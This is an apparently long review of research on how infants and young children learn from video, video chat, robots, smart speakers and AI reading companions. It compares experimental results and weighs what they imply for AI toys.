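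Despite the deficit, children do learn some things from video. Zero to Three's *What the Research Says About the Impact of Media on Children* (2022) reports that babies as young as six months can copy a simple action up to 24 hours after seeing it on television. Children have more trouble applying what they saw on a screen to the room around them. In the hidden-object task, for example, a two-year-old might watch on a television as an adult hides a toy in the next room, then go and look for it.

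Strouse and Samson found no reliable difference between live and pre-recorded video, but this is weak evidence that responsiveness is unimportant, because "live" usually meant a one-way camera feed on which the adult couldn't see the child or respond. Only five of the comparisons, all of them about language, used a two-way link. Their weighted average is a deficit of about 0.24 SD, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 0.5. This is close to the figure for all the language studies, so a two-way link doesn't obviously remove the deficit, but five small comparisons could easily miss an improvement.

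### Can toddlers learn from video chat?

Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) ran the best-known test of a two-way link. They taught 36 toddlers, aged 24 to 30 months, made-up verbs such as "meeping" for a turning action. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes three groups. One group had the experimenter in the room, and another met her over video chat. She called the toddlers in both groups by name and played with them before the lesson. The third group, the yoked control, watched a recording of her video chat with a different child.

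Each toddler then saw two clips from a children's programme side by side, one showing the new action, while a voice asked, "Where is meeping?" Toddlers who had learned in person or by video chat looked at the right clip, but those who had watched the recording did not. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development (2013), Hirsh-Pasek said young children are not good at learning language if they are "merely parked in front of screen media".

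Four years later, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Let's Chat*. They taught 176 toddlers the word "modi" for an unfamiliar object, either a mop holder or a hook. The speaker put the modi in an opaque bucket and the other object in a clear bin. Then she looked into the bucket and said, "Here's a modi! I see a modi!" To learn the word, toddlers had to work out from her gaze that she meant the object they couldn't see. Later, a different adult held out both objects and asked for the modi four times.

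The speaker was either in the room or on a screen. In the responsive version, she used the child's name and paused if the child got distracted. In the unresponsive version, she smiled and talked on a fixed schedule, whatever the child did. The table shows how many times out of four the toddlers chose correctly, where guessing would give two. Each figure comes from 22 children.

| Speaker | 24 months | 30 months |
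|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Only three groups did reliably better than guessing: both ages with the responsive speaker in the room, and the 30-month-olds with the unresponsive one there. Troseth and colleagues conclude that responsiveness on a screen was not enough. For the older toddlers, it hardly mattered whether the adult in the room responded, perhaps because children who go to nursery are used to learning from talk that isn't aimed at them.

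The two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions. Strouse and Samson calculated how much less toddlers learned from responsive video than from a responsive person in each experiment. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations in Roseberry's experiment, and 0.28 and 0.36 in the two age groups in Troseth's. All three estimates are uncertain by more than half a standard deviation in either direction, so none of them rules out the possibility that toddlers learn as much from video chat as from someone in the room.

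The experiments differ mainly in how hard the task was. Roseberry's toddlers heard each verb 12 times and took the test on a screen. Troseth's toddlers heard "modi" four times, had to infer which object it meant, and then recognise that object in real life. A small disadvantage from the screen could reduce children to guessing on the harder task but not on the easier one.

Troseth's experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from responsiveness on video either. At 30 months, toddlers who watched the responsive speaker on screen scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who watched the unresponsive one. With 22 children in each group, that difference could be chance or a real and useful effect. At 24 months, the two groups scored almost identically.

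### What a toddler expects from a screen

Roseberry's toddlers were also introduced to the person on the screen, and an earlier experiment suggests that this can matter a great deal. When Troseth, Megan Saylor and Alison Archer (2006) hid a toy, two-year-olds followed directions about three times as often from an adult in the room as from the same adult on television. The researchers then let the adult on the screen see and hear the child. She spent five minutes playing Simon Says, chatting with the parent about the child's birthday or the family pet, and telling the child to find a sticker under the child's chair. After that, the toddlers used her directions about as well as those of someone in the room.

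Five minutes of play may have taught the toddlers that this particular screen was relevant to them; it can't have improved their eyesight or memory. Most toddlers have good reason to assume that screens aren't relevant to them. In Troseth's 2018 experiment, 92% regularly watched recorded programmes, in which people ask questions but can't respond to the answers. The toddlers also had no experience of video chat, because the researchers collected the data before it became common. A toddler who now video-chats with her grandmother every week may be more likely to expect a person on a screen to respond to her, although by 2018 no published study had found that practice with video chat improved learning.

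A parent can make the same connection for the child. The University of South Dakota's *New Research from USD School of Education Shows Children Learn Best* describes an experiment by Gabrielle Strouse in which 88 toddlers aged 30 months learned words from video chat or a recording, while their parents either joined in or sat out of view. The toddlers learned best when their parents took part, even with video chat. Troseth and colleagues describe another experiment in which more children learned a new word if a parent just pointed out that the objects on the television were the same as those in the room. Troseth told Chalkbeat's *Study* (2019) that two-year-olds "need adults — not just screens — to help them understand how screens work".

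### Touching the screen, and watching with another baby

A screen can also respond without a person. In *Toddlers' word learning from contingent and noncontingent video on touchscreens* (2016), Kirkorian, Choi and Pempek showed 116 two-year-olds a video of an actress naming an object. Some children only watched, some had to touch anywhere on the screen, and others had to touch the spot where the object was.

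The youngest children learned the word only if they had to touch that spot. They didn't learn it when they could touch anywhere, although the video depended on their action just as much. Contingency seems to have helped by getting children to look at the right thing at the right moment. Tsuji and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their animated shape, which guided toddlers' gaze without teaching them the word. In Kirkorian's experiment, slightly older children could already learn by watching, and having to touch the right spot seemed to disrupt them. A prompt that helps a two-year-old may therefore distract her a few months later.

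In a 2018 follow-up to the Mandarin research, Roseberry (now publishing as Sarah Roseberry Lytle), Kuhl and Adrian Garcia-Sierra let nine-month-olds start short clips of a Mandarin speaker by touching a screen, either alone or beside another baby. The babies in pairs showed a more advanced pattern of brain activity in response to the Mandarin sounds, according to UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018).

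The second baby knew no Mandarin, so she can't have helped by teaching. The researchers think company makes a baby more alert and that alertness improves learning, which fits Kuhl's suggestion that people help partly by being exciting. If they are right, a baby might learn more from a screen when other people are around, even if those people contribute nothing to the lesson. But the evidence is a difference in brain activity in a small study, and it doesn't show that the babies in pairs would learn Mandarin words faster.

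### What the explanations predict for an AI companion

Researchers have four main explanations for the video deficit, and each leads to different expectations for an AI companion:

| If the problem with video is... | An AI character on a screen should... | An AI in a soft toy should... |
|---|---|---|
| No contingency | Teach about as well as a person, if its replies fit what the child says and does | Do the same, but miss looks and gestures if it has no camera |
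| Poorly directed attention | Help if it highlights the right object, and distract if it demands too much | Struggle to show which object it is naming |
| Difficulty in transferring from pictures to objects | Keep the deficit, however good its replies are | Avoid this part of the deficit, because it has no picture |
| Learned expectations that screens are irrelevant | Improve as children discover that it responds to them | Start without that handicap, but lose the child's trust if its replies are often irrelevant |

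None of the four explanations fits every result. Contingency explains why Roseberry's yoked group didn't learn, since those toddlers saw the same kind of picture and took the same test as the toddlers who did. But it doesn't explain why Troseth's 30-month-olds learned from an adult who ignored them.

Lack of interest is a poor explanation too. Troseth's toddlers spent more than 90% of the lesson looking at the screen, and those who looked longer didn't learn more. (The paper's averages show that the 24-month-olds watched the video more closely than the live speaker, although the reverse appears in its text.) Learning seems to depend more on where a child looks than on how long.

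Difficulty with transfer would explain why Troseth's toddlers failed with real objects while Roseberry's succeeded on a screen. But it can't explain the Mandarin result, because the test played sounds through a loudspeaker, which should have favored the babies who had been taught with recordings. Learned expectations best explain the effect of the five-minute introduction, though it also gave the children practice following directions from a screen. Strouse and Samson likewise conclude that several mechanisms probably contribute.

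These results suggest that a responsive AI character on a tablet would teach a two-year-old somewhat more than a recording would and somewhat less than a person in the room would. Better conversation would help with contingency and, over time, with the child's expectations, but it would not help the child connect a picture of a cup to the cup on the table. A designer could make that connection easier by having the character ask the child to fetch her own cup, much as the adult on the screen had children look under their chairs.

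A soft toy removes the screen, but often also the object that the child and speaker would both look at. A bear without a camera can't look at the cup it is talking about, and a toddler who doesn't know the word has no way to discover what it means. In this respect the bear is more like the sound-only Mandarin recordings than a tutor, although unlike the recordings it can reply. It would do better to talk about things in known positions, such as its own nose, paws and hat. If it said "Squeeze my paw" and used a touch sensor to confirm that the child did, it would connect a word to a solid object and require the same kind of specific response that helped Kirkorian's youngest children.

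The video deficit is less than half as large from age three, when most makers say children can start using AI toys, as it is in younger children, so it is a weaker reason to expect poor learning. Preschoolers have learned vocabulary from *Sesame Street*, which can't respond to them. They also pick up social cues from cartoons. *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning* (Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran, 2026) found that friendly groups of classmates in an animated classroom, shown on a tablet, supported word learning among 44 children aged three to five.

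In these experiments, children under three improved most reliably when an adult sat with them and connected the lesson to objects in the room. A parent can do the same with an AI companion, for example by holding up a cup when a toy bear mentions one. But many parents will hand over the bear because they need to cook dinner, and then the toddler has to make the connection alone.

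## Do infants treat a responsive machine as a social partner?

A baby might need less help from her parents to learn from a talking bear if she saw it as a social partner. She can't say whether she does, so psychologists look for behaviour that babies normally direct at people, such as gaze following. When a father turns to look at a dog, his one-year-old tends to look the same way, which helps her work out what "dog" means. People don't follow the turn of a swivel chair in this way, so a baby who follows the turn of a machine may be treating it as something that can see.

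### A furry object without a face

In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) sat 12-month-olds opposite a brown, furry object about the size of a dog. For a minute, hidden experimenters made it beep when the baby made a sound and flash its lights when the baby moved. Then it turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers counted how often the baby looked to each side.

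The object had eyes, ears and a nose for some babies and no face for others. Half of the groups were yoked controls. The table shows how many more times, on average, babies looked the way the object turned than the opposite way, so zero would mean no preference.

| | Responded to the baby | Replayed responses to another baby |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| No face | 1.35 | −0.46 |

Babies followed the object's turns if it either had a face or responded to them, and having both made little difference. They ignored the turns of the faceless, unresponsive object, although it had the same fur and moved in the same way. Another group faced an adult stranger who answered their sounds with "um hum" and winked when they moved. That group scored 1.62, hardly more than the babies who faced the responsive object with a face. But each group had only 13 to 20 babies, so the true difference between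 person and object could be more than one look in either direction.

Adults reacted to the object in much the same way. When it had a face or responded, they explained its turning with remarks such as "it was looking around the room". When it had no face and didn't respond, most described a brown thing that made noise and turned.

Before the test, an assistant greeted the object and asked how it was. The responsive version turned to her and beeped back, while the unresponsive one stayed silent. The babies had therefore seen the responsive object reply to an adult as well as to them, and either experience could have convinced them that it was a social partner. The researchers also counted any look to the correct side, even if the baby never found the lamp that the object was facing.

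Later work supports the idea that a machine doesn't need to look human for infants to treat it as a social partner. Tsuji and colleagues taught toddlers with a faceless animated shape. They cite an experiment in which eight-month-olds followed the turns of automated objects that had responded to the babies' gaze.

### Watching a robot play with an adult

Babies may also judge a machine by how other people treat it. *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants* (Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 64 babies aged 18 months and a metallic robot 50 centimetres tall. Each baby watched the robot for less than two minutes, and the robot never responded to the baby.

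In one group, an adult sat beside the baby and played with the robot. She asked, "Where is your tummy?" and it touched its torso. It copied her arm movements, and then she copied a few of the robot's. An operator in the next room triggered each movement, but adults who tried the set-up thought the robot could see and hear. In the other groups, the researchers disrupted this exchange in different ways. The adult then left the room, and the robot turned its head towards one of two toys on each of four trials.

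A baby gained one point each time her first look went to the toy the robot looked at and lost one each time it went to the other toy, so scores could range from −4 to 4.

| What the baby had watched | Followed the robot's gaze at least once | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult playing together | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moving while the adult sat still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Robot and adult both moving, but out of step | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
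| Adult playing while the robot stayed still | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that babies who had seen the robot interact treated it as "a psychological agent that could see". Only that group scored reliably above zero. However, with 16 babies per group, its average is too close to the second group's to tell them apart, so part of the effect may come from having seen the robot move at all. The difference from the group that saw a motionless robot is larger, but those babies had watched it ignore an adult who was talking to it. The babies may have concluded, as the researchers suggest, that it couldn't see.

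Rajesh Rao, who worked on the robot, said in a University of Washington news release that a companion robot needs to interact socially as well as look human. Timing alone may not persuade an onlooker that something is an agent, though. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) report four experiments on entities that exchanged signals with an experimenter, and argue that the social context also guides this judgment.

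Babies get this kind of evidence every day in families that talk to a smart speaker. A baby who hears her brother ask the speaker for a song, and then hears the song, might start to treat the speaker as something that listens before it has ever answered her. The robot experiment makes this plausible, but the robot had a head and arms, which a smart speaker lacks.

### Following a robot without learning from it

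Following a gaze is useful to a baby mainly because she can learn about whatever is being looked at. In *The power of human gaze on infant learning*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues (2013) showed 12-month-olds videos of a person or a robot looking at an object. The babies followed both gazes, but only the person's helped them learn about the object. The study tested whether they took in the object itself, without requiring them to learn its name.

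A related experiment suggests why. According to a summary from the Japanese Psychological Association (2021), 12-month-olds who saw a person look at an empty spot expected an object to appear there, but those who saw a robot look did not. Ten-month-olds had no such expectation in either case. A one-year-old may therefore follow a robot's gaze without expecting to see anything there.

In *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?*, Okumura and colleagues found that 12-month-olds processed an object better when a robot talked while looking at it. Sounds that weren't speech did not help. The finding applies less clearly to plush toys with fixed eyes, which can't shift their gaze to an object.

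These robots were also at a disadvantage because they appeared in recordings and couldn't respond to the baby. Familiarity might matter too, since by 12 months a baby has seen people look at interesting things thousands of times, while most babies in 2013 had never encountered a robot. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of robots and children under three, and found that many researchers wanted to know whether more exposure would change the results. If it does, babies who grow up with robots could learn more from a robot's gaze than Okumura's babies did.

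### Eye contact with a robot

Samuli Linnunsalo and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland measured how babies' bodies respond when a robot looks at them (Dolan, 2024, *Robots' eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants*). They sat 114 babies aged six to eight months in front of a person, a humanoid robot called Nao and a vase. The person and the robot each introduced themselves with nods and gestures, then looked either at the baby or away.

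Electrodes on the babies' faces picked up more activity in the smiling muscles when the person or the robot looked at them. When either one looked away, the babies' brow muscles were more active and their hearts slowed more, which usually means closer attention. Linnunsalo suggests that babies of this age are starting to get interested in what others are looking at. Gaze direction made no difference to how long the babies looked or how much they sweated, a common measure of emotional arousal.

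The vase was a weak control. Babies looked at it for less time than at the person or the robot, but it had no eyes and had never greeted them. They might have responded to any object with eyes. Linnunsalo told Dolan that the team could not rule this out and did not know how much simpler the robot could have been and still get the same response. A better comparison would be a doll that could only move its eyes. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that babies respond to a robot's eyes much as they respond to a person's, but not that they take the robot for a social being.

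### Babbling at a toy car

Michael Goldstein had shown that well-timed replies improve babbling. In a later study, described by Medical Xpress (2024), he and his colleagues put more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months in a playroom with either a stranger or a remote-controlled car. For some babies, the stranger or car responded to babbling as often as the baby's own caregiver would.

The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* reports that the babies babbled most when the responsive car stopped responding. Babies also babble more when an adult's face goes still, so this was close to a still-face experiment with a machine. The babies had evidently learned that their sounds affected the car. But this doesn't show that they treated it as a social partner, since a baby may also shake a rattle harder when it stops making a noise.

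Goldstein thinks the car probably wouldn't work with two-year-olds. They know more about toy cars and conversation, so they may expect more than a well-timed movement.

A more recent experiment used an artificial agent that answered babies by imitating their sounds. *Sense of agency in infant vocalisations* (2026) reports that the babies vocalised more and more while the agent was echoing them. When it stopped, they showed a hint of the extra burst of sound, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance. Together the two experiments show that a machine can encourage a baby to make sounds, but not that the baby learns any words from it.

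### Can an on-screen agent teach words?

Two experiments by Sho Tsuji and her colleagues come closer to what an AI tutor would do, but their results seem to conflict. Both used an animated character and an eye-tracker, which let a computer respond to where the child was looking.

In *Communicative cues in the absence of a human interaction partner*, Tsuji, Jincho and colleagues (2020) taught 36 Japanese 12-month-olds names for unfamiliar objects. In one version of the lesson, a character responded to the baby's gaze and indicated which object it was naming, while in the other it did neither. When the babies later heard a name, they looked at the correct object more if they had learned it from the first version.

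Tsuji, Fievet and Cristia (2020) later compared a virtual character with human teachers in *Toddler word learning from contingent screens with and without human presence*, an experiment with 16-month-olds. Each toddler learned two new words, and every teacher followed the same script. The researchers deliberately limited the human teachers. The woman on video chat, for example, couldn't see the toddler's face and knew only where the toddler was looking.

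| Teacher | How the teacher responded | Did toddlers learn the words? |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | Reacted to the toddler's gaze | Yes |
| Person on video chat | Reacted to the gaze position shown by the eye-tracker | Not reliably; scores overlapped with both other groups |
| Virtual character | Followed the toddler's gaze, smiled and named the object | No; significantly worse than with the person in the room |

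Both results can be right because the experiments made different comparisons. The one with 12-month-olds compared a good artificial teacher with a bad one, while the one with 16-month-olds compared an artificial teacher with a person and with guessing. For example, using invented numbers, babies might look at the correct object 47% of the time after the bad lesson and 54% after the good one. The good lesson would have helped, but 54% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing, and a human teacher might have brought them to 60%.

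The better lesson for 12-month-olds also combined two improvements, responding to the babies' gaze and indicating which of two objects a new word named, so the experiment can't show that responsiveness caused the gain. In Tsuji's earlier experiment with the faceless shape, only responsiveness varied, and toddlers didn't learn the word from either version. Indicating the right object may have helped the 12-month-olds more than responding to their gaze, although the two experiments used different characters and ages.

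The person in the room did surprisingly well for someone who followed a script, reacted only to the toddler's gaze and gave few of the usual social cues. The virtual character followed the same script, so better conversation can't explain her advantage over it. Her advantage must come from being human, being in the room or both. The middling results for video chat fit any of these explanations, as does Troseth and colleagues' finding that a responsive person on a screen wasn't enough to teach toddlers a word.

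Tsuji's team didn't test a partner that is in the room but isn't human, such as a talking bear. The nearest evidence in Flatebø and colleagues' review comes from studies of imitation. Children aged one to three copied what robots did with objects, such as putting a rattle together and shaking it, whether the robot was beside them or on a screen. They were more likely to copy a robot if they had spent more time interacting with it first, but they still copied people more often. A toy in the room might therefore teach a toddler something, though probably less than a person would.

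### Two-year-olds in conversation with a toy robot

Researchers can study how toddlers treat a machine more directly once the toddlers can talk. Between 1991 and 2000, Philip Dunham, Frances Dunham and their colleagues had two-year-olds chat with Robie Sr., a small toy robot in a sweater and cap that spoke through a built-in speaker. They wanted to study conversation without the gestures and glances that a person can't help giving. No software of the time could have followed a two-year-old's conversation, so people must have supplied the robot's relevant replies.

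In the first experiment that Flatebø and colleagues summarise, 24-month-olds stayed on a topic for longer and talked during more of their play with the robot when it repeated what they had said and added to it. In the second, 24-month-olds were more likely to continue a topic when the robot gave a relevant reply than when it changed the subject, so they evidently noticed what it said and not just that it had spoken.

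The third experiment tested how children respond when a robot asks them to clarify what they said. A general question such as "What?" requires a child to repeat the whole sentence, while a specific one such as "You want the what?" requires only a single word. Toddlers of 27 and 33 months gave suitable answers to both kinds of question. A machine that asks a good question after a misunderstanding can therefore get a useful answer from a child under three.

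Some of the children seemed to regard Robie Sr. as more than a machine, inviting it to dance or apologising after bumping into it. These are anecdotes, and children also apologise to dolls. The experiments measured how well the children kept up a conversation with the robot, but didn't test whether they spoke better afterwards or talked differently with their parents.

### Has AI got past the social gate?

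In *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, Suskind writes that in six-month-olds, the brain regions responsible for social skills respond to robots as they do to humans. She concludes that artificial agents can bypass a child's "social gate", a defence that she says has until now ensured that our brains learn only from human input.

Suskind's claim about brain regions goes beyond the evidence she cites elsewhere. In her article for Time, she argues more cautiously that social cues may work similarly for humans and robots "in certain contexts", and links to the Finnish experiment and to Flatebø and colleagues' review. The Finnish team measured looking, heart rate, sweating and facial muscle activity. If the claim about brain regions is based on the same experiment, the experiment doesn't support it, because Dolan's account includes no brain recordings.

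She also describes the gate more broadly than Kuhl, who applies it only to natural speech. Babies can learn other things without a person. Flatebø and colleagues report that six- to eight-month-olds imitated a robot's movements and learned that their own movements could activate the robot.

Suskind's claim that babies respond to machines socially has stronger support. Babies follow a responsive object's gaze, and their smiling muscles react to a robot's eyes. Flatebø and colleagues describe an experiment in which babies of 6 to 14 months distinguished a human from a mechanical-looking robot but not from a very lifelike android. However, in three of the 29 studies, researchers reported that some young children were afraid of the robot.

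But a baby can respond socially to a machine without learning much from it, and Kuhl's gate concerns learning. In Okumura's study, babies followed the robot's gaze but learned less about the object than when they followed a person's. In Tsuji's, 16-month-olds did not reliably learn words from a character that smiled and followed their gaze. If the gate exists, these machines did not fully open it, though they got the babies' attention. A stronger test would repeat Kuhl's Mandarin lessons with a responsive robot as the tutor.

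These machines could do harm even if babies learn poorly from them. If a baby gives a machine the attention she would give a person but learns less from it, an hour with the machine is a worse use of her time than an hour with her grandmother. It may still be better than an hour alone in a playpen.

Suskind's larger fear is that machines will shape how children form relationships, and these experiments can't test that. Most of them lasted minutes, and a baby who smiles at a robot for that long may still go only to her mother when she is hurt. Of the 29 studies in the review, only one observed children with a robot over a long period. It reported that toddlers aged 12 to 24 months perceived the robot as a social partner. That finding doesn't show whether the experience changed how they got on with people.

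The machines in these experiments were also much simpler than current AI companions. In 24 of the 29 studies, the robot performed pre-programmed actions. Flatebø and colleagues' search ended in May 2023, before most AI toys went on sale. None of the experiments described here used generative AI. Even in the 2026 experiment, the agent only imitated the babies' sounds.

Generative AI would probably change the results more for two-year-olds than for babies. A seven-month-old mainly needs something that reacts when she babbles, which a remote-controlled car can do. The two-year-olds who talked to Robie Sr. kept a conversation going when its replies stayed on their topic. In the 1990s, keeping the replies on topic required a person who could understand what a toddler meant. A language model can now do this if the speech-recognition software gets the toddler's words right.

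## What can preschoolers learn by talking with an AI?

Children get much more from a talking machine once they can hold a conversation. By about three, most can follow a voice without a face, ask about things they can't see, and stay on one topic for several turns. The video deficit is also smaller by this age. *Same benefits, different communication patterns* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes studies of smart speakers in family homes, where children asked about science, maths and language, and one child asked whether unicorns exist.

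These abilities grow gradually between the ages of three and seven. Toy makers market to children as young as three, but most of the children in the research were four or older.

### A smart speaker that asks about the story

Adults who read to children often stop to ask a question and then build on the answer. Researchers call this dialogic reading, and trials with parents and teachers have found that it helps children follow stories and learn words. Ying Xu's team programmed a smart speaker to read a picture book aloud, pausing at nine points to ask a prepared question. Software sorted the child's answer into one of a few categories and chose a matching reply. In a trial with 90 children aged three to six, those who read with the speaker understood the story about as well as those who read with an adult.

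A second trial separated the effect of the questions from that of the partner. Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022), in *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, randomly assigned 117 children of the same ages to hear a story from a speaker or an adult, with or without questions. Each child turned the pages of a printed book about three bears who break their mother's seashell and set off to find another. The text answered some of the questions ("What did the bears break?"), and the child had to work out the answers to others. After about 15 minutes, the researchers scored each child's memory and understanding of the story from 0 to 23.

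| Reader | Average score with questions | Average score without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 11.6 | 8.7 |
| Adult | 11.2 | 9.9 |

Asking children questions raised their scores by 0.51 SD, after accounting for age, vocabulary and experience with voice assistants. Children scored 0.14 SD lower overall with the speaker than with a person, but this difference was not reliable. Their scores with the speaker could truly be anything from about 0.4 SD lower to 0.1 SD higher, so people may still have a modest advantage.

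The adults in this trial also had to follow the speaker's script, so they couldn't ask a child about the shells she collected last summer, as a parent might. The trial is therefore good evidence that questions help children whether a person or a speaker asks them, but weaker evidence that a speaker can match a parent. The test covered only the book the children had just heard, so the trial didn't measure whether weeks of such reading would improve their language more generally.

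In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues ran a similar four-way trial with 148 children from less well-off families in Beijing. The children who benefited from the chatbot's questions already had stronger language skills. This casts doubt on the hope that AI reading partners will help the children who get the least practice at home. Xu's team found no sign that a child's vocabulary changed the benefit, but at least three-quarters of the children in their trial were above the national average, so the trial included few who struggled.

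A device can also help parents ask the questions. In *The Role of Bilingual Discussion Prompts in Shared E-Book Reading*, a 2022 trial in China, 107 parent–child pairs read an English e-book together. The children were three to seven years old and learning English as a second language. The 64 children whose e-book included discussion prompts understood the story better than the others.

### A robot playmate at preschool

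Xu's speaker had no body, and each child talked with it only briefly. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019) analysed children's interactions with a robot over a longer period. Seventeen children aged four to six, at two Boston-area preschools, played with a furry robot named Green in eight sessions over about two months. In each 10- to 15-minute session, the robot told a story about a scene on a tablet and then invited the child to tell one. A person controlled the robot remotely, listening to the child and choosing when it should smile, say "Ooh!" or continue.

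Children copied more of the robot's language as the weeks passed, and those who copied more of its phrases scored higher on a test of words from its stories. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal suggest that copying reflects rapport, and that rapport may help children learn. But a child who picks up language easily might copy more and learn more words regardless of how she felt about the robot. The study also had no group without a robot, so we can't tell how many of the words the children would have learned anyway.

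In the second half of the study, the robot matched its stories to the language level of 12 of the children. These children copied it more, and their speaking style became more like the robot's. The result is promising for software that adapts to each child, but only five children heard unmatched stories for comparison.

The robot's replies depended on a human listener, so the study tested what a very good machine might achieve, years before such a machine existed. The researchers had found in pilot sessions that children younger than four might tell no story and were less likely to follow the game's rules.

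### Vocabulary and comprehension with generative AI

A language model can reply to an answer that no programmer expected. The best test so far of whether this helps is *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, all learning English as a foreign language, to read an e-book with an AI partner or a parent. Children in the AI group understood the story better, immediately and at a later test. The two groups did about equally well at learning words and retelling the story.

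However, Schooling Frontier's *A study of 67 children shows the answer* reports that the researchers designed the AI for dialogic reading but gave the parents no training in it. Many parents used the time to drill English words and asked little about the plot. In Xu's trials, where the adult and the speaker asked the same questions, children did not understand the story better with the speaker. The AI's advantage in comprehension may therefore come from a better lesson plan, which a parent could learn.

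Younger children may need a person more than older children do. *AI vs. Parent*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, followed 10 children aged 3.7 to 7.7 through 150 home literacy sessions over six weeks. Each child had lessons from both an AI and a parent. The AI and the parents followed the lesson plans about equally closely, but the younger children learned more with their parents, while the older ones did as well or better with the AI.

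Ten children are too few to show at what age the balance shifts, and one or two unusual families could produce the pattern. It is consistent with Xu's second trial, where older children seemed to gain more from questions, though that result could be chance. If the pattern is real, AI is the poorest substitute for three-year-olds, the youngest children in the toy makers' age range.

In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) put a storytelling robot in the homes of 10 children aged four to six for eight days. Parents chose four words for their child to learn, such as "clumsy", "permission" or "gumption", and a language model wrote stories around them on themes the child liked. Each child listened to about 14 stories. A typical story used its target word seven times, so children heard each word roughly 25 times.

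By the end, the children recognised an average of 2.6 more of their four words than before. Some also used the words elsewhere. When one girl's parent asked her about a book character who kept trying to ride a bike, she answered, "Perseverance... and gumption!"

The figure of 2.6 words probably overstates what the robot taught. The children had recognised almost none of the words at the start, which suggests that the study used words they had just got wrong. If the test offered four pictures per word, as such tests usually do, lucky guesses alone would raise the second score by nearly one word. There was also no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from parents using words they had just chosen, such as "gumption", at home.

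The largest recent trial suggests that a robot works best alongside a parent. Zeng, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *We are stronger together*, randomly assigned 203 Chinese kindergartners, on average just over five years old, to four kinds of reading with mathematical storybooks for four weeks:

| Reading partner | Result |
|---|---|
| Parent and robot, with questions | Greatest gains in mathematical language and in number skills, still present at a later test |
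| Robot alone, with questions | Smaller gains in mathematical language, still present at the later test; no gain in number skills |
| Parent alone, with questions | Smaller gains than with parent and robot together |
| Parent alone, without prompts to ask questions | The comparison group |

A research assistant secretly operated the robot in the sessions with parents, so a fully automatic one might do worse. The later test is still useful, because most studies of this kind measure learning only at the end. Gains from parent coaching sometimes vanished within months, and gains from an AI lesson could easily vanish too.

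### Engagement and warmth

Children can learn equally well from an adult and a smart speaker, yet talk less about the story with the speaker. In Xu's 2022 trial, the researchers divided the videos into five-second segments. When the reader asked questions, children said something about the story in 18% of segments with an adult and 13% with the speaker. Without questions, the figures were 9% and 3%. Children smiled and laughed about as often with either partner, although the adult's matter-of-fact script contained little humor.

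In the 2021 trial, children spoke more clearly to the speaker but gave the adult longer, more varied and more relevant answers. The difference was larger for questions that required an inference. The children may have thought the speaker needed simple speech. Similarly, parents of ELLA's users noticed their children slowing down, speaking up and using fuller sentences so that the robot would understand.

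As with the toys that carry on after mishearing, the child has to fix most of the misunderstandings. One girl in the ELLA study told the robot to wait while she fetched her toy axolotl, because the story had been about one. The robot kept asking about the story while she was out of the room. When she came back and held up the toy, it explained the meaning of "gumption" instead of responding to the toy as a grandmother would have.

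In Xiao and colleagues' study, children who read with the AI scored higher on comprehension and paid more visual attention, but those who read with a parent showed more emotion and said more about the story.

Two studies by overlapping teams compared children's storytelling with ChatGPT and with a parent. In *Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent*, Chin, Lee and colleagues (2024) observed eight parent–child pairs. The children had shorter, more frequent exchanges with their parents than with ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave more praise, and more children chose it as their favourite partner.

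In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 23 children aged five and six. The AI appeared as Fluffo, an animated red panda. Each child told stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both. In the same amount of time, children took more than four times as many conversational turns with their parent as with Fluffo. Part of that gap comes from the laboratory procedure, in which a researcher checked each of the AI's replies before Fluffo spoke it. Fluffo also told long stretches of story, which left less time for turns.

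The rate was no higher when the parent joined Fluffo and the child. That session always came last, so the children may have been tired, but the result suggests that having a parent in the room may not be enough to produce ordinary conversation. The children didn't seem to mind the slower pace. Of the 19 who named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven Fluffo with a parent, and four the parent alone. Only two of the 23 had used an AI chatbot before, so novelty could explain much of Fluffo's appeal.

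### Do children trust what an AI tells them?

A child who can ask a machine questions also has to decide whether to believe the answers. Xu and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which children called voice assistants smart, knowledgeable and truthful. Kim's team asked children a series of yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, and gave one point for each "yes":

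| Type of ability | Fluffo (out of 5) | Parent (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Feeling, such as being happy or sad | 3.6 | 4.9 |

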